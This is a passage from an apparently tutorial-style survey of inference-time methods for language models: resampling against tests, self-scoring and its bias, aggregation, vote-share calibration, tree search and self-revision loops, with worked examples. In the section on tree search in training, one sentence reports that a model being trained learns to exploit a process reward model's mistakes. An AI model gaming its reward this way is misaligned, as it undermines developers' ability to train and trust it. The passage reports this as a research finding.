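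A program's test suite can act as a scorer that only accepts or rejects, and then the simplest procedure is to keep generating until something passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, show why this has a ceiling. Suppose 20 percent of a model's attempts at a task are correct and pass the tests, 5 percent are wrong but pass anyway, and the rest fail. The first attempt to pass is correct with probability

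$$\frac{0.20}{0.20+0.05}=0.8$$

Drawing more answers and choosing one raises the success rate from 20 percent to nearly 80, but no higher. A stronger model that is right 85 percent of the time on its first attempt will do better, however many answers the weaker model draws.

Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to accept solutions, then used more thorough tests to check which accepted solutions worked. Weaker models wrote a larger share of solutions that passed the original tests but failed the thorough ones. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited retries. The accepted but faulty programs also broke more of the prompt's naming and formatting rules than the correct programs did.

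They then asked how many attempts are worth making if computation is free but a faulty program does harm. The answer was often fewer than ten, because tasks that need many attempts tend to be hard ones, where a program that passes the check is more likely to be faulty. When a faulty program does more harm than a correct one does good, the best number of attempts for a weak model can be zero. The models are now old and the programming tasks were simple, but the ceiling applies to any check that lets wrong answers through. A checker that never accepts a wrong answer, such as the program that evaluated expressions in the four-number puzzle, imposes no such ceiling.

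### When the model scores its own answers

Without tests or a trained reward model, people often ask the model to score its own candidates. One remedy for unreliable scores is to score each candidate several times and average the results. Buvanesh and colleagues show how much this helps.

They start from a measure called ranking error. For each problem they take every possible pair of one correct and one incorrect candidate, and count how often the incorrect one scores at least as high. For a single pair, let $Z$ be 1 when that happens and 0 when it doesn't, and let $p$ be the probability that $Z$ is 1. Since $Z$ is always 0 or 1, $Z^2=Z$, and so

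$$p=E[Z^2]=\underbrace{(E[Z])^2}_{\text{squared bias}}+\underbrace{\text{Var}(Z)}_{\text{variance}}=p^2+p(1-p)$$

If the scorer misorders a pair 30 percent of the time, its error of 0.3 consists of 0.09 squared bias and 0.21 variance. If it misorders the pair 90 percent of the time, the split is 0.81 and 0.09, which is mostly bias because the scorer makes the same mistake fairly consistently.

Suppose a scorer compares ten pairs of candidates, misordering each of the first nine pairs 40 percent of the time and the tenth 90 percent of the time. The average error is 0.45, half of it squared bias and half variance. Now suppose that averaging many scores for each candidate always puts each pair in the order that single scores gave most often. The first nine pairs are then always ordered correctly and the tenth always incorrectly. The variance falls to zero and the squared bias falls from 0.225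 to 0.1, but averaging more scores doesn't reduce the squared bias any further.

Buvanesh and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. They drew 128 candidates per problem from two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics, code and puzzles, then ran each scoring procedure 20 times to estimate $p$ for every pair. Between the tenth and twentieth rounds of scoring, variance fell by 19 to 28 percent, while squared bias changed by at most 8 percent. By the twentieth round, bias made up 66 to 87 percent of the ranking error, and they estimate that its share would reach 91 to 99 percent if scoring continued indefinitely.

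Ranking error is an average over pairs of candidates, but the user receives only the top candidate. One wrong answer that always scores highest can make the final choice wrong even if nearly every other pair is ordered correctly. Larger pools are more likely to contain such an answer. With a tournament method that compares candidates two at a time, GPT-OSS-20B's selection gap on code grew from roughly 5 points with eight candidates to 11 with 128.

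Buvanesh and colleagues propose a simple alternative called SCORPIO. It shuffles the candidates, splits them into groups of four, and has the model score all four in one call. It repeats this with new groups, then averages each candidate's scores. Three rounds over 128 candidates take 96 calls instead of the 384 needed to score each one alone three times, though each call processes more text. On mathematics and puzzles, SCORPIO's best accuracy was 2 to 7 points above that of the strongest alternative. On code it was about the same.

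One of their problems shows why comparison helps. It asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers that satisfy some equations. Of 128 attempts, 45 gave the correct answer, 1/576, while 67 gave 576, so a vote would have chosen the wrong answer. The failed solution they examine assumed that all three numbers were greater than 1, which the problem did not state. The model gave this solution 10 out of 10 in 19 of 20 trials when it read the solution alone, but only 1 or 2 in 17 of 20 trials when it judged the solution in random groups of four. In one of those groups, a single candidate had answered 1/576, and seeing the smaller value led the model to check whether the assumption was necessary, an objection it had not raised when it read the faulty solution alone. Larger groups are not always better, because groups of eight increased bias on code.

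Even with grouping, accuracy levelled off an average of 14.3 points below pass@128. There was also a gap with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much more capable model, which made eight attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1. The accuracy of SCORPIO's choices levelled off about 9 points below pass@8, while variance kept falling and bias stayed flat. The model compared summaries of the attempts, so some of the gap may come from details that the summaries left out.

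Using a different judge can remove errors that repetition can't. When GPT-OSS-20B scored Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the accuracy of the chosen answer rose from 67.6 to 75.0 percent on mathematics and from 57.0 to 71.6 percent on code. GPT-OSS-20B is the more capable model, which explains part of the gain. But a fourth model, Gemma-4-E4B, had about the same bias as Qwen3.5-4B on code and still disagreed with it on 13.9 percent of pairs. Combining judges that make different mistakes therefore looks promising, though this part of the work is preliminary.

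### Getting more out of each score

A model judge loses information when it has to give its score as a whole number. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, found that ordinary model judges gave tied scores to 27 percent of the pairs they compared on Terminal-Bench. Their method averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. Suppose the model assigns one candidate a 60 percent probability of a 7 and 40 percent of an 8, and another 60 percent of a 7 and 40 percent of a 5. Both get a 7 if the most probable score is used, but their averages are 7.4 and 6.2, which separates them without extra model calls.

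Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one. Increasing the scoring scale from one level to 20 raised this rate from 73.1 to 77.5 percent, and repeating the scoring 16 times instead of doing it once raised it from 74.7 to 77.4 percent. Combining scores on three separate criteria gave 78.3 percent, compared with 75.2 to 76.4 percent for any one criterion. These gains are useful, but more than a fifth of the pairs were still ranked in the wrong order.

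They also cut the number of comparisons. Comparing every pair among 20 candidates takes 190 calls. Their tournament first arranges the candidates in a random ring and compares neighbours, so each candidate is shown first once and second once, which cancels the model's preference for either position. It then compares every candidate with the few leaders. With two leaders, the tournament takes 57 comparisons. Buvanesh and colleagues tested it against their own random groups with GPT-OSS-20B. The groups scored 8 points higher on mathematics and matched the tournament on code, using less compute.

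### Writing a new answer from the old ones

Selection can only return an answer already in the pool. Aggregation can in principle do better, because two wrong solutions may each contain a correct step that the other lacks.

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, apply this repeatedly, without an outside checker. The model first writes 16 solutions. In each round, it receives the question 16 times, each time with four solutions drawn at random from the pool, and writes an improved one. The 16 new solutions replace the old pool. After ten rounds, the program returns one solution at random.

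The table below gives their results, in percent, for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model. AIME and HMMT are mathematics competitions, LiveCodeBench is a programming benchmark, and SuperGPQA consists of graduate-level multiple-choice questions.

| Procedure | AIME-25 | HMMT-25 | LiveCodeBench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 43.9 | 27.2 | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Sampling, with the model rejecting its own bad answers | 48.2 | 32.8 | 50.9 | 46.2 |
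| Majority voting | 68.3 | 35.0 | – | 48.2 |
| One round of aggregation | 56.5 | 36.2 | 51.9 | 45.9 |
| Recursive self-aggregation | 73.2 | 47.6 | 56.7 | 47.4 |

Voting, sampling with rejection and recursive aggregation were allowed the same number of generated answers, though in aggregation the model also has to read four old solutions for each new one. Recursive aggregation did best except on multiple-choice questions, where voting was slightly better and far simpler. Voting also beat the model's own judgement of its answers on every benchmark that allowed both. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, recursive aggregation raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 37.8 to 59.3 percent.

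Over successive rounds, the accuracy of the average solution rose towards the pool's pass@N, which Venkatraman and colleagues treat as an upper limit. On mathematics, pass@N hardly changed, so most of the improvement seems to have come from correct answers spreading through the pool, rather than from the model combining fragments to solve problems that no candidate had solved. On code, pass@N fell by 6 to 8 percent, so some correct solutions disappeared from the pool.

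A flawed approach can spread in the same way. When Buvanesh and colleagues ran this procedure with GPT-OSS-20B on code, enlarging the pool from eight to 128 used about 16 times as much computation and lowered final accuracy by 6 points. On one problem, the model tried to call a tool to test its logic in 5.8 percent of the first pool of 128 responses and 40 percent of the last. Nearly all these responses failed because the benchmark required a complete program and provided no tools. With a pool of eight, such responses stayed rare. Venkatraman and colleagues had recommended larger pools for better final accuracy, although they too saw small drops at the largest sizes on two tasks.

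SCORPIO fixed this by scoring the pool between rounds and discarding the lower-scoring half each time. Calls to nonexistent tools almost disappeared, accuracy on that problem rose from 40 to 87 percent, and larger pools became better than smaller ones. Such calls are easy to spot, but a biased scorer would presumably let some other fault spread.

A model that is good at solving problems in a single attempt isn't necessarily good at combining several attempts. After Venkatraman and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B further on solving problems directly, it did worse under recursive aggregation in four of five tests than it had before the training. When they also trained it on examples of aggregation, it usually did better than before. Someone who switches to a newer model should therefore test the whole procedure again.

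### Vote share as a confidence estimate

People may also read an answer's share of the vote as the probability that it is right, so that an answer given in nine of ten attempts seems 90 percent certain. This reading is accurate only if vote shares are calibrated, and *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026) explains what that requires. Across all four-option questions on which the votes split 60, 20, 10 and 10 percent, the leading answer must be right on 60 percent of the questions, the second on 20 percent, and the other two on 10 percent each.

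The vote share estimates how often the model gives an answer, and nothing in the voting procedure makes it match the chance that the answer is correct. If the model gives the same wrong answer nearly every time, that answer gets a high vote share. Still, Wang and colleagues found that agreement rose with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested using low agreement as a warning sign. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that agreement also tracks correctness for reasoning models, across 36 combinations of model and dataset, but notes that agreement is not a probability of being correct.

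Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested the idea on harder questions. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course drew 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 family models, 50 per question. The questions came from AIME and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options. The rank correlation between agreement among samples and whether the majority answer was correct was positive in all 12 conditions, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

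Agreement was the least reliable sign of a correct answer for the largest model, GPT-4.1. It reached at least 80 percent agreement on 77 percent of its GPQA results, and 48 percent of those high-agreement answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini, when it reasoned step by step, was wrong on 28 percent of its high-agreement answers, so a system that accepted any answer with at least 80 percent agreement would have done worse with the larger model. None of the models tested is a reasoning model, so the error rates may not carry over to current systems, but the results show that a model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate.

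*Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) finds that in panels of models, vote share often understates accuracy on GSM8K and on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, but often overstates it on TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. This pattern also varied with how the models communicated before voting, even when the panel's accuracy barely changed. Agreement after a discussion is weaker evidence than the same level of agreement among models that never saw one another's answers.

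Choosing the majority answer among long responses requires a way to decide which ones agree. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) extends majority selection to free-form text. Its confidence scores are about as well calibrated as ordinary vote shares on short answers, and much better calibrated than those of an earlier method on long answers. The score still measures consensus, so, like vote shares, it can mislead when every attempt makes the same mistake.

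Small samples also add noise. If a model gives an answer 80 percent of the time, the share in ten samples has a standard error of about 13 points, so the difference between seven and nine votes could easily be chance. Ding finds agreement most useful for deciding where to spend more computation, for instance by drawing extra samples only when the first few disagree. Using agreement as a confidence score requires a set of your own questions with known answers. You can group these questions by vote share, count how often the leading answer was right in each group, and report that figure instead of the vote share. Changing the model or the prompt requires a new count.

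## Searching a tree of partial answers

When a model samples complete answers, an early mistake ruins the rest of the answer. Yao and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its steps for hard Game of 24 puzzles, and around 60 percent of its attempts had already failed after the first step. In the puzzle with 4, 9, 10 and 13, for instance, an attempt that starts with 4 + 9 can't reach 24. A tree search is meant to catch such failures early, so it needs a way to judge an unfinished solution.

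### How Tree of Thoughts works

Setting up Tree of Thoughts starts with choosing the size of a step, which Yao and colleagues call a thought. A step should be large enough to judge, which a single token usually isn't, and small enough for the model to write several promising versions. A whole book is too large to write coherently in one go. A step is one line of arithmetic in the Game of 24 and one word in a crossword.

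The model then generates several possible next steps. Listing them in one reply works well for short steps, because the earlier ones are in the model's context and it avoids repeating them. For longer steps, such as paragraphs, separate samples work better, since two of them will rarely be the same.

Next, the model scores each state, meaning the question plus the steps so far. In the number puzzle, it tries a few combinations and considers whether the remaining numbers are far too big or too small, then labels the state "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program has the model label each state three times and combines the results. Essay plans are hard to score one at a time, so the model compares them and votes for the most promising.

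An ordinary search program decides which states to extend. Breadth-first search extends all the surviving states by one step, keeps the best few and repeats. Suppose it keeps five, and the model proposes these six first steps for 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, 6 × (13 − 9) |
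| 13 − 10 = 3 | 3, 4, 9 | Yes, (9 − 3) × 4 |
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 4, 13, 19 | Yes, (19 − 13) × 4 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 × 13 = 130 | 4, 9, 130 | No |

The scorer has to estimate the last column. It should easily reject the state containing 130, but 10, 13 and 13 look more promising because 10 + 13 is 23, so this dead end may well be the fifth state kept. That does little harm as long as a good state is kept too. At the second level, the model proposes steps from all five states. From 3, 4 and 9 it can take 9 − 3 = 6, leaving 4 and 6, while the dead end produces pairs such as 13 and 23, which can't make 24. At the third level, 4 × 6 = 24 completes the solution, which the model writes as (9 − (13 − 10)) × 4.

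Depth-first search follows the most promising branch until it reaches an answer or the scorer rates the state as hopeless. In the second case, the program prunes the state and everything that could follow from it, then backtracks to the previous state to try the next option. Yao and colleagues used depth-first search for five-by-five crosswords. After each new word, the model evaluated whether every remaining clue still had a possible answer that fit the letters in place. If any clue didn't, the program went back a word.

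### What the original experiments found

Yao and colleagues tested GPT-4 in May 2023 on 100 relatively hard number puzzles.

| Procedure | Puzzles solved (%) | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Single-shot answer | 7.3 | – |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 | – |
| Majority vote over 100 chains of thought | 9.0 | – |
| Up to ten revisions, with a signal when the answer is wrong | 27 | – |
| Best of 100 single-shot answers | 33 | $0.13 |
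| Best of 100 chains of thought | 49 | $0.47 |
| Tree search keeping one state per level | 45 | – |
| Tree search keeping five states per level | 74 | $0.74 |

The two best-of-100 rows are pass@100 figures, which are a fair comparison here because a program can identify the correct attempt. The wider tree solved about 50% more puzzles than the best of 100 chains of thought. It generated fewer tokens (about 5,500 versus 6,700) but cost more.

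On 20 crosswords, the tree search got 60 percent of the words right and completed four puzzles, while chain of thought got 15.6 percent of the words. The search got only 20 percent of the words without backtracking and 41.5 percent without pruning. Pruning therefore helped overall, but it also removed some correct answers. For example, GPT-4 mistook the obsolete word "agend" for a misspelling and judged a correct grid impossible. The search without pruning reached the correct grid in four puzzles, three of which the pruned search failed to solve within its limit of 100 steps. It submitted only one of those four grids because the program had no reliable way to choose which grid to submit.

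The gains were much smaller on tasks that GPT-4 already did well. On 100 questions from GSM8K, a simple tree search scored 90 percent and chain of thought scored 86. On StrategyQA, where Yao and colleagues say the difficulty is knowing the facts, tree search scored 83 percent and chain of thought scored 82.

### What Monte Carlo tree search adds

In Tree of Thoughts, the scorer guesses how an unfinished solution will turn out. Monte Carlo tree search usually finishes the solution to find out. The method comes from game-playing programs, and a typical version for text repeats four operations:

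1. **Selection.** Starting from the question, the program follows the most promising branches down to a state that it has not fully explored.
2. **Expansion.** The model writes one or more next steps from that state.
3. **Simulation.** The model completes the solution from there, and a checker scores the result.
4. **Backpropagation.** The program passes the score back up the tree and updates its record of every state on the path.

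"Most promising" has a particular meaning here. A common rule selects the branch with the largest value of

$$\bar v_i + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}$$

where $\bar v_i$ is the average score of the completions that went through branch $i$, $n_i$ is the number of those completions, $N$ is the total for all the branches at that point, and $c$ controls how much the program explores. Suppose $c$ is 1, one branch has averaged 0.6 over ten completions, and another has averaged 0.5 over two. Their values are 1.10 and 1.61, so the program tries the second branch next, even though its average is lower. The bonus for neglected branches shrinks as they collect completions, and the averages come to matter more.

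Monte Carlo tree search can therefore return to a branch that starts badly, whereas Tree of Thoughts drops it permanently. In their survey of tree search, Wei and colleagues consider the Monte Carlo method more robust when intermediate steps are deceptive or useful feedback is rare. They prefer Tree of Thoughts when time is short or the scorer is well calibrated. The extra robustness takes a lot of computation, as their typical settings for mathematics use 16 to 128 completions.

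The program also needs a rule for combining scores. If one of five completions from a state passes the software tests, the average score is 0.2 and the maximum is 1. The maximum makes sense when the tests are reliable, because the user needs only one working program. If the scorer sometimes overrates bad answers, the maximum has the same weakness as best-of-N. Wei and colleagues recommend the maximum for pass-or-fail checks and the average for noisier scores.

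In some versions, each state is a complete answer and each branch is a rewrite of it. The goal is then to find the best draft, and the quality of the rewrites matters as much as the search rule.

### How accurate the scorer has to be

Suppose only one branch leads to the solution and the search prunes three times. If the right branch survives each pruning with probability 0.9, independently of the others, it survives all three with probability

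$$0.9^3=0.729$$

If the branch leading to the correct answer has an 80 percent chance of surviving each pruning, it has a 51 percent chance of surviving three, so the search loses the answer nearly half the time. On a longer problem with ten prunings, a 90 percent chance at each one leaves a 35 percent chance of surviving them all. Raising that overall chance to 90 percent requires a survival rate of about 99 percent per pruning.

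Scoring errors do less harm in the number puzzle, since four of the six first steps in the table lead to a solution. If two right paths share no steps, each survives with probability 0.729, and the errors are independent, then at least one path survives with probability 0.927. The errors often won't be independent, because the same scorer judges both paths. Keeping more states also makes the search less likely to drop the right branch, which is presumably why the tree that kept five did much better than the tree that kept one.

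In *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, Chen, White and colleagues (2024) tested how accurate the scorer, which they call a discriminator, must be for tree search to help. They had CodeLlama-13B, a small programming model, write database queries and short programs for GSM8K problems. They simulated discriminators of different accuracy by taking correct scores and reversing some at random. They compared a form of Monte Carlo tree search with re-ranking (another name for best-of-N), which uses the scorer only once, to choose among finished programs. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the discriminator was right 80 percent of the time or less, and did better only at about 90 percent.

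Few of the real models they tested were that accurate. When they showed GPT-4-Turbo a correct program and a wrong one, it scored the correct one higher 94 percent of the time on GSM8K but only about 76 percent of the time on the two query benchmarks. CodeLlama-13B did so 49.4 percent of the time on the harder of those benchmarks, no better than chance. In half of a sample of its errors there, it had given the higher score to a query that would not run. Running each query and giving the failures a score of zero raised its accuracy to 78.8 percent.

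Even with this check, tree search solved fewer questions than re-ranking on the easier query benchmark, 67.5 percent against 70.3. Both methods used a discriminator that Chen and colleagues had trained for the task and that was also given the query results. Tree search was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. Of the 28 questions that only re-ranking got right, tree search failed on 17 because the discriminator ranked a wrong program above a correct one. On the other 11, the search stopped before it found a correct program.

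A perfect discriminator didn't solve every problem either. Before any completion has succeeded, every partial program can have a score of zero, so the search has no basis for choosing between branches.

The 90 percent threshold comes from two kinds of task and one small, old model, so it is a rough guide at best. The quality of the proposals also matters, because even a good scorer can protect the right branch only if the model proposes it. Yao and colleagues tested this on the number puzzle by using different models to propose and score steps. The search solved 64 percent of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored them, but only 31 percent when the models swapped roles.

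### Tree search in training

A developer can also use tree search during training, to find good solutions for the model to learn from. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried this while developing its reasoning model R1 but gave it up (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). The researchers prompted the model to mark its reasoning steps and used a value model, which estimates how well a partial solution will turn out, to guide a Monte Carlo search. They then trained both models on the solutions the search found and repeated the process, much as researchers had trained AlphaGo and AlphaZero to play board games.

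The first obstacle was the number of possible continuations. A chess position usually allows a few dozen moves, while a language model chooses from tens of thousands of tokens at each step. The team limited how far the search could extend each state, but the search could then get stuck on a solution that was better than similar ones but not the best. The second obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect everything the search produces. The team found it hard to train a value model accurate enough for the main model to keep improving.

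The team also had trouble with process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. It is often unclear where one step ends and the next begins, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. In large-scale training, the model being trained also learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

DeepSeek trained R1 mainly by rewarding correct final answers in mathematics and code, and R1 learned to check its work, backtrack and try alternatives within a single chain of thought. Tree search is therefore likely to help a reasoning model like R1 less than it helped GPT-4 in 2023.

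Guo and colleagues say that their failures don't show that the approach can't produce good reasoning models, and that tree search can still improve answers when a good value model is available. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, R1's accuracy was 79.8 percent with one attempt and 86.7 percent with a majority vote. At least one of 64 attempts was correct on 90.0 percent of problems (pass@64). The vote therefore achieved most of the gain possible from choosing among 64 attempts, and tree search could add much more only by finding solutions that those attempts missed.

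Later teams have had more success using tree search during training. *DeepSearch* (2025) built Monte Carlo tree search into reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95 percent on mathematics benchmarks, a record for that size, and used 5.7 times fewer GPU hours.

*TSLM* (Kim, Doo and Seo, 2026) trained Llama 3 8B to write the search tree itself. The training examples included failed branches, with markers for dead ends, goals and states worth extending. The trained model solved every Game of 24 test puzzle. An external tree search with a conventionally trained version of the same model solved 32 percent, even though a puzzle counted as solved if any of the search's first 100 endings was right. On GSM8K, where no program could generate the complete trees for training, the two methods scored 61.6 and 62.3 percent respectively. The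 method requires retraining, so it can't help someone with a fixed model.

### Newer ways to search

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) describes the best search when the scorer is perfect. For each state, this scorer gives the average number of further steps that the best possible method would need to reach the solution. The search draws a next step from its current state, moves to the new state if it is closer to the solution, and otherwise discards it and draws again. It never has to return to an older state, because every older state is further from the solution than the current one. Azarmehr and colleagues prove that no other method needs fewer steps on average. The resulting tree is called a caterpillar because it is a single path with discarded steps hanging off it.

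Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and any wrong step ruins the answer. Starting from the beginning after each mistake takes 1,024 attempts on average. Retrying only the failed step takes 20 sampled steps on average. This is the best case for tree search, and it depends on recognising a wrong step immediately.

The proof assumes perfect scores, but Azarmehr and colleagues also examine two kinds of error. If errors are random and independent, the search can score each state several times and combine the results, which keeps the amount of computation manageable. If errors follow an unfavorable pattern, the search can take exponentially long, even when every score is within a small percentage of the correct value. Repeated scoring of whole answers has a similar limitation, since it reduces variance but not bias.

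On the same 100 number puzzles, also with GPT-4, their method solved 81 percent using 15,300 tokens per puzzle, while Tree of Thoughts solved 74 percent using 19,200. This result only weakly supports the theorem. The version they tested can return to any earlier state, because committing to a single path is risky when the scores are only estimates. They also counted a puzzle as solved if either of two runs succeeded. Yao and colleagues reported only about 6,900 tokens per puzzle for Tree of Thoughts, so the size of the saving depends on which count is right.

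Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, do without separate scoring calls. They use the probabilities that the model assigned to the steps as it wrote them. Their program always extends the state $s$ with the lowest cost,

$$\text{cost}(s)=\frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

where $g(s)$ is the number of steps so far and $\pi(s)$ is the product of their probabilities. Suppose the model gives one first step a probability of 0.51 and another 0.49. A depth-first search would commit to the first and might explore everything below it. Here the costs are 1.96 and 2.04, so the program extends the first step once. If the two states that follow each have a further probability of 0.5, their cost is 7.84, and the program switches to the other branch.

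The cost also limits the length of the search. If a finished answer is four steps deep and each step has a probability of 0.5, its cost is 64, and the program will reach a finished answer after extending at most 64 states. That answer may be wrong, since the program stops at the first one it reaches. If the correct answer is also four steps deep but one of its steps has a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, its cost is 3,200, and the program will probably finish a wrong answer first.

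The new method beat depth-first search in most tests and tied in the rest when the budget was large enough for depth-first search to finish every problem. Depth-first search was slightly ahead at a few intermediate budgets. The new method's largest gain was on PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 70.4 percent instead of 49.0. No model had more than 8 billion parameters, and the hardest planning problems remained almost entirely unsolved. Pendurkar and Sharon left out the Game of 24 because their smallest model proposed invalid steps more than 40 percent of the time. The gains came even though Wang and colleagues had found that model probabilities barely separated right answers from wrong ones. A signal too weak for choosing a final answer may still help in deciding what to try next, especially when it requires no extra computation.

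Tree search also needs branches that differ, but in open-ended writing they are often alike. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026) replaces random variation with action templates, a menu of choices about what to write next. When arguing for a ban on single-use plastics, for instance, the model might choose to give an example of a ban that worked. The program then starts the next step with "For example".

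Bamberger and colleagues tested this on NoveltyBench, a set of creative prompts, by drawing eight responses to each and counting how many were really different. At a temperature of 1, Tree of Thoughts averaged 2.78 different responses, chain of thought 3.00 and the templates 4.94. A model also rated the templates' responses highest for quality. Chain of thought reached 3.76 when its prompt included the same choices as the templates, so part of the gain came from listing those choices. The trees were only one step deep, so the test shows the value of varied branches but provides little evidence about search. The method also requires control over the opening words of each step, and Bamberger and colleagues note that the commercial interfaces for GPT, Claude and Gemini don't offer this.

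### Which tasks suit a tree

Tree search suits problems that have short steps, partial answers that a program or model can check, and early mistakes that ruin everything after them. Examples include number puzzles, crosswords, and some planning and programming tasks, if the tests are good. Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo methods routinely gain 10 to 40 percent over greedy decoding in mathematics and programming, where reliable checks exist. They find little benefit on open-ended text, and recommend re-ranking or a vote among a few answers when the scorer is weak or the problem is short and easy.

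Tree search is difficult to apply to prose because the value of a paragraph depends on what follows it, and a slow opening may suit the ending. Yao and colleagues still got better passages with tree search than with chain-of-thought prompting. They asked GPT-4 to write four coherent paragraphs, each ending in a given sentence, and had it choose among five plans and then among five passages. Some of the researchers compared the results without knowing which method had produced them. They preferred the tree-search passage in 41 cases and the chain-of-thought passage in 21. GPT-4 gave the tree-search passages an average of 7.56 out of 10 for coherence. But asking the model to revise its single-shot passages raised their average from 6.19 to 7.67, slightly above tree search, which cost about five times as much as a single attempt.

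In some problems, the value of a short step becomes clear only at the end. An algebraic substitution, for example, may look pointless until it simplifies the last line. Monte Carlo search is the better choice for these problems because it scores a step by the answers it leads to, but it needs a reliable way to check those answers and enough completions for some of them to be correct.

Testing tree search on problems with known solutions before adopting it can show where each failure began. If the model never generated the right step, the search needs a better model or more varied proposals. If the scorer dropped the right step, keeping more states or adding a program that rejects invalid ones may help. If the search reached the right answer but returned another, the method for choosing the final answer needs improvement. The same test should include best-of-N with the same token budget. If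 the results are about equal, best-of-N is the better choice because it is simpler and can generate all its candidates at once.

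## Asking the model to criticise and revise its own answer

A revision loop is much simpler to set up than a tree search, and it did slightly better when GPT-4 wrote four-paragraph passages. The new answer usually replaces the old one, so the result depends on how many wrong answers the model corrects and how many right ones it makes wrong.

### The loop and its prompts

A basic loop has three prompts and a stopping rule. The prompts below are illustrations for problems with one correct answer.

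- **Answer.** "Solve this problem. Write out your steps, check that you have used every condition, and give the final answer on the last line."
- **Critique.** "Here are a problem and a proposed answer, which may be right or wrong. Check each step against the problem. Quote any step that is wrong, explain why, and say what to do instead. If you find no error, write NO ERROR."
- **Revision.** "Here are the problem, the answer and a critique, which may itself be mistaken. Correct the errors you can confirm. If there are none, repeat the answer unchanged."
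- **Stopping rule.** The program stops when the critique contains NO ERROR, when the final answer stays the same, or after three rounds.

Some loops skip the written critique and simply ask for a better answer. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this direct refinement. Self-Refine (Madaan and colleagues) runs for up to four rounds, and each revision prompt includes all the earlier drafts and critiques so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

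The critique prompt above allows for the answer being right because a request to find problems suggests that there are some. Huang and colleagues print two examples from GPT-3.5. In one, Christina invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags for each, since a quarter of them won't come. Bags cost $2 each. The model subtracted the four absent friends and then multiplied the remaining 12 by 0.75, which counted the absences twice and gave $18. When told to find problems with its answer, it corrected the total to $24. In the other, Terry eats two yogurts a day, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered that 30 days of yogurt cost $75. When given the same instruction, it wrongly reported a mistake.

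A useful critique also names a particular fault and proposes a change. Madaan and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite reviews to express the opposite sentiment. It scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with no feedback. Feedback made less difference when the task was to make programs faster, where the scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

Revision loops often have crude stopping rules. According to *CyberCorrect* (2026), they tend to run for a fixed number of rounds or until the budget runs out, and they can't return to an earlier answer. Saving every draft takes very little storage and solves the second problem, provided there is a way to tell which draft was better.

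### Counting repairs and damage

Let $a$ be the model's initial accuracy, $r$ its recovery rate and $h$ its harm rate. Since a share $1-a$ of the answers start out wrong and a share $a$ start out right, the change in accuracy is

$$\Delta=(1-a)\,r-a\,h$$

Suppose that, on a 1,000-question test, revision repairs 40 percent of wrong answers ($r = 0.40$) and spoils 5 percent of right ones ($h = 0.05$). A model that starts at 50 percent accuracy repairs 200 of its 500 wrong answers and spoils 25 of its 500 right ones, so it gains 17.5 points. A model that starts at 90 percent repairs 40 of its 100 wrong answers but spoils 45 of its 900 right ones, so it loses half a point. The second model is eight times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

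If the rates stay the same, accuracy after another round is

$$a_{t+1}=a_t(1-h)+(1-a_t)\,r=r+(1-r-h)\,a_t$$

Accuracy stops changing when $a_{t+1}=a_t$, which happens at

$$a^*=\frac{r}{r+h}=\frac{0.40}{0.45}=0.889$$

Subtracting $a^*$ from both sides of the previous equation gives $a_{t+1}-a^*=(1-r-h)(a_t-a^*)$. In this example, each round shrinks the distance to $a^*$ to 55 percent of what it was, so the starting accuracy matters less each round.

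| Starting accuracy (%) | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 62.0 | 74.1 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| 50 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 82.4 | 86.9 | 88.9 |
| 90 | 89.5 | 89.2 | 89.1 | 88.9 | 88.9 |

A single round of revision improves accuracy if the model starts below the limit of 88.9 percent and reduces it if the model starts above. Individual answers keep changing even at the limit. In each round the model corrects 4.4 percent of all its answers and makes another 4.4 percent wrong, so the answer a user gets can depend on when the program stops.

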